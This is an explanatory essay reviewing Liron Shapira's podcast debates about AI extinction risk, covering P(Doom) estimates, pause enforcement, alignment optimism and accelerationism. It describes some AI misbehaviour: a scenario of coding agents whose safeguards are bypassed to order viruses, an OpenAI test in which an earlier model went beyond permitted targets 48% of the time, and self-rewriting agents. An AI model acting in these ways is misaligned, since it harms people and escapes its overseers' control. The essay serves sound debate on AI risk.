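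The success of Euclid and Darwin shows that deep questions can have answers. But Euclid had a proof and Darwin had a great deal of evidence, so their success doesn't show that this answer is right. Shapira said he was not an expert in the relevant mathematics or neuroscience, and that so far he was "getting away with saying this".

### Noah Smith's tenfold update

In *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira welcomed Smith back in March 2026 with what he called breaking news. Smith had put the risk of total extinction at 0.1% in December, and now he said about 10%. But the new figure includes a collapse of civilisation that leaves survivors, which Smith guessed he would have put at 1% before. So his estimate for collapse had risen tenfold, while his estimate for a godlike AI killing everyone had hardly changed. Shapira suggested 5% for a collapse that humanity never recovers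 from, which is closer to what he means by doom, but Smith said he couldn't give a useful number.

The 10% figure has little evidence to support it. Smith had asked several AI models, which started at 1.5%, and badgered them until they reached 10%. He also cited a 2023 study in which forecasts clustered around zero and 10%.

Smith had changed his mind after seeing what AI agents can do. He used to expect that powerful agents would soon wander off task or develop aims of their own, which would alert people to the danger. Instead, they were staying obedient for longer and longer. He expects AI to go from chatbot to genie to god, and fears the genie most because it will grant anyone's wish. In his main scenario, an angry teenager gets round the safeguards on some coding agents and has them set up a shell company and order deadly viruses from a lab.

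Smith is reassured when an agent disobeys, because it might also refuse a terrible order, much as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov helped prevent a nuclear retaliation. He also thinks that small disasters caused by agents would give society a warning before a large one. Shapira, too, fears obedient AIs controlled by many people, but Smith's scenario requires only one user and no superintelligence.

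Smith complained during the interview about how Shapira questioned him. Shapira asked what Smith would have said if he had been thinking about this last year, or if Shapira had asked him then, which are two different questions. Smith answered the first with "about ten percent". When Shapira wondered aloud what had happened to the big update, Smith told him he was bad at asking about conditional probabilities. Later, Shapira guessed that Smith liked disobedient agents because people would find them harder to use, and Smith told him to ask for the explanation instead of trying to "guess and check". The guess matched Smith's first reason but missed his second, the warning to society.

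Towards the end, Shapira asked whether Yudkowsky deserved some credit for expecting agents. Smith said he thought less of Yudkowsky than before. He argued that Yudkowsky and his followers, by talking only about superintelligence, had made it harder to warn policymakers about anything else, and that their record on policy was "nil". He said this would be true even if they were completely right, because governments don't take drastic action against something that has never happened. As an example, he said officials had heard for years that someone might fly a plane into a building and did nothing until it happened. He wanted Shapira to start with bioterrorism and move on to superintelligence once people were frightened of that. He also said that people in Washington always check first that he isn't "with the Yudkowsky people".

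Shapira conceded that he doesn't really talk to people in Washington and that Smith might be right about how to communicate. But he said some officials do support Yudkowsky's institute, a few of them only in private. His main defence was that he can't hope for good policy while nearly everyone's P(Doom) is far too low. Smith answered that Shapira would never get people's estimates high enough because, by his own account, almost nobody changes their mind.

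Neither of them had much evidence about what persuades officials, but Smith at least talks to some. For someone with Shapira's beliefs, though, Smith's plan has a drawback, because measures against bioterrorism, such as stricter checks at labs that make viruses, would do little to stop a company from building a superintelligence.

The two did agree that people should be more scared. Brodski had been less sure, because he had seen supporters of the cause fall into deep depression. Shapira asked whether he would give almost everyone a very high P(Doom) if he could, and Brodski said he might not, unless they could still live normal lives. Shapira compared fear to a fever, which is unpleasant but helps fight the infection.

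### A pause, and how to enforce it

Shapira wants an international treaty to pause AI, and told Bonnell that chips should report how people use them and have remote shut-offs. He calls himself a libertarian and finds this much central control annoying. In the June livestream, he said he would stop upgrading frontier capabilities today, until researchers have some theory of what a superintelligence would want. People could keep the models they already have. He would settle for governments and companies preparing to pause, and admitted that policy isn't really his area of expertise.

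Narayanan objected that a pause would cause a depression, because companies will spend $1–1.5 trillion on AI over two years and need growth to earn it back. Shapira thought today's models had enough uses to earn back the money, but gave no figures. He himself raises the bigger difficulty that a treaty controlling data centres would gain only a few years if a laptop can eventually run a superintelligence. He told Bonnell that "we're still screwed" even in his ideal scenario.

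Shapira debated enforcement with Alioto after the April attack on Altman's property. In *Time* in March 2023, Yudkowsky had urged governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". Alioto said this was a call for violence, though not lawless violence, and he blamed only the attacker for the attack. He thought such language was easy to misread and hurt Yudkowsky's cause.

Shapira answered that any serious law ultimately relies on force against someone who refuses to stop breaking it. He expected that if all the major AI powers signed, nobody would dare to build a banned data centre. He said Yudkowsky had to name the last resort because a country might accept mild sanctions of, say, $1 billion a year in order to build a superintelligence. When Shapira asked about guards who shoot intruders at vital infrastructure, Alioto said that proposing such a policy would also be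 violent rhetoric, though justified. Their disagreement was partly about wording, since Alioto would have accepted the article if it had said "sufficient enforcement", knowing that this could include airstrikes.

Alioto's more substantial objection was that Shapira kept describing a country that breaks a treaty the world has voted for, whereas Yudkowsky wrote of a country "outside the agreement". Shapira conceded that if only the United States and China signed, and then bombed a data centre in France, people could fairly call the bombing lawless. His defence depends on the treaty having very broad support, which Yudkowsky's passage does not require.

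In June 2026 the Trump administration, acting without a treaty, used export controls to temporarily restrict access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Shapira called the intervention a "clown show" with bad motives and no thought for China, but he was still happy about it because it showed that governments can act. Narayanan worried that selective, unexplained orders amount to "a small tyranny" and make people in tech mistrust the government.

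The order fit Shapira's own proposal poorly, because it took away finished models, which he would let people keep. As far as he could tell, officials had acted because they considered a way around the model's safeguards dangerous. That concern is much closer to the kind of threat Smith had told him to talk about than to a superintelligence taking over the world.

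## Where do sceptics and accelerationists part from his argument?

### Too many things would have to go wrong

Robin Hanson, who put the chance of doom below 1% when he debated Shapira in 2024, thinks the case for doom requires a break with history. Innovation has mostly come as many small improvements that spread from one firm or country to the next, so the leader rarely gets far ahead. If AI develops the same way, rivals and governments will have time to respond before any one system can overpower them all.

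Shapira judges a mind by how well it can steer outcomes, and by that measure humans did break with history when they left every other animal behind. The topics Shapira listed after the debate include whether brain size or culture explains this. If people pulled ahead because each generation could build on what the last one had learned, their example gives less reason to expect a sudden jump in AI. Growth figures can't settle that question or rule out a gradual kind of doom, in which the economy keeps growing smoothly while AIs run more and more of it and people lose their say. Hanson's argument is much stronger against foom than against this gradual loss of control.

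Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, arrived at his 2.6% in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He thinks five things must all happen for a misaligned AI to kill or permanently disempower everyone. He estimates the chance of each, assuming nothing else has prevented doom, and multiplies the five estimates together. The last two columns below show how his total changes if just one estimate is slightly more pessimistic.

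| What has to happen | Adelstein's estimate | Gloomier estimate | New total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone builds superintelligent agents | 90% | 95% | 2.7% |
| Ordinary training fails to align them | 30% | 40% | 3.5% |
| Better alignment methods fail too | 30% | 40% | 3.5% |
| People don't shut AI down after a near miss | 40% | 50% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 90% | 2.9% |

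Adelstein's total is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. None of the five changes raises it much on its own, but together they raise it to 6.8%. Adelstein himself raised the last estimate from 70% to 80% after learning that an ordinary PC could probably run an AI model, which increased his total from 2.3% to 2.6%.

In February 2026 Adelstein defended the calculation on the show. Shapira's notes for the episode, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), suggest that Adelstein may have committed the multiple stage fallacy, a term Yudkowsky coined about ten years ago. People who multiply a chain of estimates tend to forget how much they would have learned from the failure of earlier safeguards, avoid estimates close to 100%, and leave out other routes to the same result.

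Max Harms, who works on alignment at Yudkowsky's institute, makes the charge in more detail in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He asks why Adelstein has two separate steps for alignment, which together imply a 91% chance that somebody aligns superintelligence in time. If Adelstein had asked that as one question and answered 70%, his total would have been 8.6%. Harms also points out that Adelstein counts evidence twice. Adelstein's reasons for trusting the better methods include reinforcement learning, in which developers reward an AI for good behaviour, but that step assumes this sort of training has already failed.

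Multiplying probabilities can also exaggerate danger. Harms imagines someone who guesses that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. Each guess sounds reassuring, but together they imply a 63% chance of extinction.

Shapira's charge is partly right, because the alignment steps do look too optimistic. But Adelstein said explicitly that his estimates were conditional, and multiplying conditional probabilities is valid. Correcting the steps also doesn't get close to Shapira's 50%, which would require the five estimates to average about 87%. Bates adds in *Dissolving AI Risk* that if doom needs several uncertain steps, low-risk worlds will outnumber high-risk ones. That may be true, but P(Doom) should be the average risk across all those worlds, and a few very dangerous ones can keep that average high.

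The two men disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers. Adelstein gives a separate chance of about 8% that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way, such as deliberate misuse. That brings his total to between 10% and 11%, just inside Shapira's "sane zone". He also thinks most of the value at stake would be lost in futures that people survive but that fall far short of their potential. The worst of those would count as doom under Shapira's first definition. According to Doom Debates, they agreed that the world might need a global pause.

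### Ordinary training may be enough

Adelstein gives a 70% chance that today's methods would avoid a catastrophe without any breakthrough. He mainly means reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. He compares it to feeding a rat when it does one thing and shocking it when it does another. Shapira replied that developers are building "goal engines", which he likened to nuclear cores in friendly wrappers, and that a pleasant personality is little evidence of whether anyone can contain what is inside.

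Quintin Pope, then a fifth-year PhD student in AI at Oregon State University, had given Shapira a more technical version of the optimistic case in October 2023. Shapira republished the debate in March 2026 as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*. Pope thought alignment was "basically solved" in the way car suspension was solved by the 1960s. Suspensions from that time would not suit a modern racing car, but engineers knew how to keep improving them as cars got faster.

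Shapira answered that human feedback works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. In his example, a future AI shows people a string of DNA and asks whether to put it into an organism. They say yes because it looks harmless, and everyone is dead two days later.

Pope asked how the AI would have become so good at biology. In his view, a neural network's abilities closely follow its training data. To learn to write moving poetry, it needs examples that someone has marked as good or bad, or a chance to test which of its poems make people cry. People can understand those signals, at least in part, so they should be able to judge an AI's work in roughly the areas where it becomes capable.

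Shapira thought the same reasoning would have failed a million years ago. Beavers had evolved to build dams, and nobody looking at them would have predicted that an animal would one day go to the moon. Pope said he wouldn't have made that mistake, because nearly everything a beaver learns dies with it, so a species that could pass its knowledge on would obviously progress much faster. Since Pope can explain the human leap this way, he doesn't think it shows that learning systems in general tend to make such leaps.

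They then argued about how far reasoning can go beyond data. Pope cited Einstein, who he said already knew a great deal about what physical laws look like. Shapira thought a pamphlet of physical intuitions would be enough for a long chain of breakthroughs. He also cited MuZero, a program that learned board games without being given the rules. Pope answered that its games against itself were its training data, and that it was learning to imitate its own successes. Pope was right, but this weakens his case about oversight, because a system that generates its own data depends less on examples that people understand.

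Shapira repeatedly asked whether RLHF would work on an AI that could take any goal and find superhuman ways to achieve it. Pope, whose P(Doom) was 4%, found the description too vague and doubted that anyone would build such an AI. He added that even an AI that could reason far beyond its training data would still get its aims from that data, and would also be better at applying what it had been taught about how to behave.

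At the end of the debate, Shapira said he had "slightly updated" because Pope had made it easier to picture a future in which people survive. He still wasn't convinced about the moon. He gave a 50% chance of doom by 2040 in that debate, and his estimate has barely changed since.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI reports in *GPT‑6 Astra*, its page introducing the recent model of that name, that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. This is the kind of progress Pope expected, because developers noticed a failure and the next model didn't repeat it on the test.

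But OpenAI knew what to test for because it had already seen how the earlier agents misbehaved. Shapira's DNA example is about a failure that people don't recognise until it is too late, and a test modelled on a known incident can't show that developers would catch that kind of failure.

### A superintelligence might prefer to cooperate

The exercise scientist Mike Israetel argued in debates with Shapira in May 2025 and May 2026 that a superintelligence would have reason to cooperate. The general argument is that conflict uses up resources and its outcome is uncertain, while cooperation can benefit both sides. This argument is most convincing for the first superintelligences, which would still need people to run power stations and chip factories. It weakens as machines take over that work, because people would then have to offer something worth more than the land and energy they use.

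Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field in the 2000s, made a related argument in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He said that agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who compete and hide things, so he expects superintelligences to join into a "mindplex", a word Yudkowsky invented for him to describe something between a mind and a society. Shapira asked whether the AIs in a mindplex would care about people, or whether having to live with each other would be enough to keep us safe. Goertzel said they would care, if their makers did the job right. So in his account, people's safety depends on the AIs' values, because cooperation between the AIs doesn't protect anyone by itself.

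Shapira expects AI's ability to achieve goals to grow exponentially, as computing power has. He argues that, unlike computers, which can all get faster without harming each other, agents share one "game board", where one agent's success can prevent another's. Goertzel called this "childish". He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter at tag whenever he liked, but winning playground games isn't what his life is about. Goertzel spares his daughter because he loves her, so his comparison assumes that AI would care about people, which is what he needs to show.

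After his second debate with Israetel, Shapira was accused of rationalizing. He discussed the charge on the show and put it in the title of his 15 May livestream, "Liron Caught Rationalizing!?" He is especially open to that suspicion on this subject because his Icarus curve can explain almost any amount of friendly behaviour.

### Building it faster

Effective accelerationists object to slowing AI down at all. Their best-known spokesman is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he starts from dissipative adaptation, the idea that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture and use more of it. He thinks life began this way. As quoted in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, he wants people to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that can find and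 use more energy. On this view, holding back AI means resisting the process that produced life and civilisation.

Shapira argued with Verdon, the pseudonymous Bayeslord and others for nearly four hours in September 2023. In his notes to the recording, *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (Shapira, 2025), he gives an opponent's summary of their position as a rule that faster technology is always best for humanity, with no exception for AI. The two sides also discussed whether chaos limits how far ahead any intelligence can predict, and whether hardware and slow physical processes would hold back a self-improving AI.

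Those are good objections to an AI that carries out one flawless plan, because in a chaotic system tiny measurement errors soon ruin a forecast, however clever the forecaster. But generals win wars without predicting the weather a month ahead. A superintelligence could revise its plans as it went, and would only have to do this better than its opponents.

The argument from physics has a bigger gap. Even if matter does tend towards greater use of energy, the result need not be good or include people. An AI that replaced humanity and covered the Earth in power stations would fit the trend. Some accelerationists accept this. On Shapira's show, Lumpenspace put the chance that superintelligence supersedes humanity at 30% and was fine with it. He and Shapira therefore disagree partly about whether a good future has to include people.

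Goertzel does want people to be there. He prefers d/acc, a version of accelerationism that favours decentralised or defensive technology. He worries most about the period between the first human-level AGI, which he expects by about 2029, and superintelligence a few years later. He fears that Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin could each control an early AGI and race to upgrade it. He thinks a world without AGI is dangerous too, because of nuclear and biological weapons. When Shapira asked for his P(Doom), Goertzel said there was no rational way to estimate it and offered "π percent".

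Shapira then asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that would halve the time everyone needed for their next breakthrough. Goertzel said he would turn it, because he expects his own group to reach AGI first either way. But a six-month lead would shrink to three months, leaving the winner less time to make its AGI safe before a rival catches up.

Goertzel also called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading". He accepted that a brilliant mind with terrible goals is probably possible, but objected that nobody will pick a mind at random. He said that developers will shape an AI much as parents shape a child, and that his three adult children had turned out pretty nice. Shapira replied that it is hard to know how much of a child's compassion is built in. Goertzel agreed that an AI's designers would have to supply the built-in part, but thought this would be no harder than other major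 engineering projects.

Goertzel's own research is less reassuring. He has tried and failed to convince himself that a nasty superintelligence would become kind. He has a mathematical argument that a kind, well-designed one would probably stay kind as it rewrote itself, but it doesn't cover an AI that has only just reached human level, which is the stage he fears most. His group's experimental agents already rewrite their own code and sometimes disable themselves, so they now test each change on a copy first. Goertzel thinks researchers will have to solve the problem partly through experiments like these, and they would have half as long to do so if he turned Shapira's dial.

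### AI may stay limited

In May 2026 Shapira released an episode criticising Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for downplaying AI's capabilities in 2024. Scepticism of this kind looks weaker now than it did then. Pope's 2023 predictions are a fairer test, because he was specific and expected a lot from AI.

He thought that by 2028 an AI might match the best programmer in every language, while also being fast and cheap. Much of this happened sooner. By March 2026 Shapira was claiming that Claude Code had made him 700% more productive, though he was judging his own work.

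Pope was more doubtful that reasoning could take an AI far beyond its training data. The day after the Casado episode, Shapira discussed on a livestream how OpenAI had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. No training text could have contained that result. Pope's view still holds in a weaker form, because an AI can get reliable feedback on mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line, but can't get feedback as reliable on a plan to run a company or take over a country.

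Shapira lists his own "failed unemployment forecast" among the topics of his 2025 crossover with *The Bayesian Conspiracy*. He hasn't become more cautious about jobs since then, and in March 2026 he posted an interview titled "I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job".

A failed forecast about jobs is weak evidence against his forecast of extinction, since an AI could get out of control without first putting millions of people out of work. But if Hanson is right that innovations take time to spread, firms may be slow to replace their staff even when AI can already do the work.
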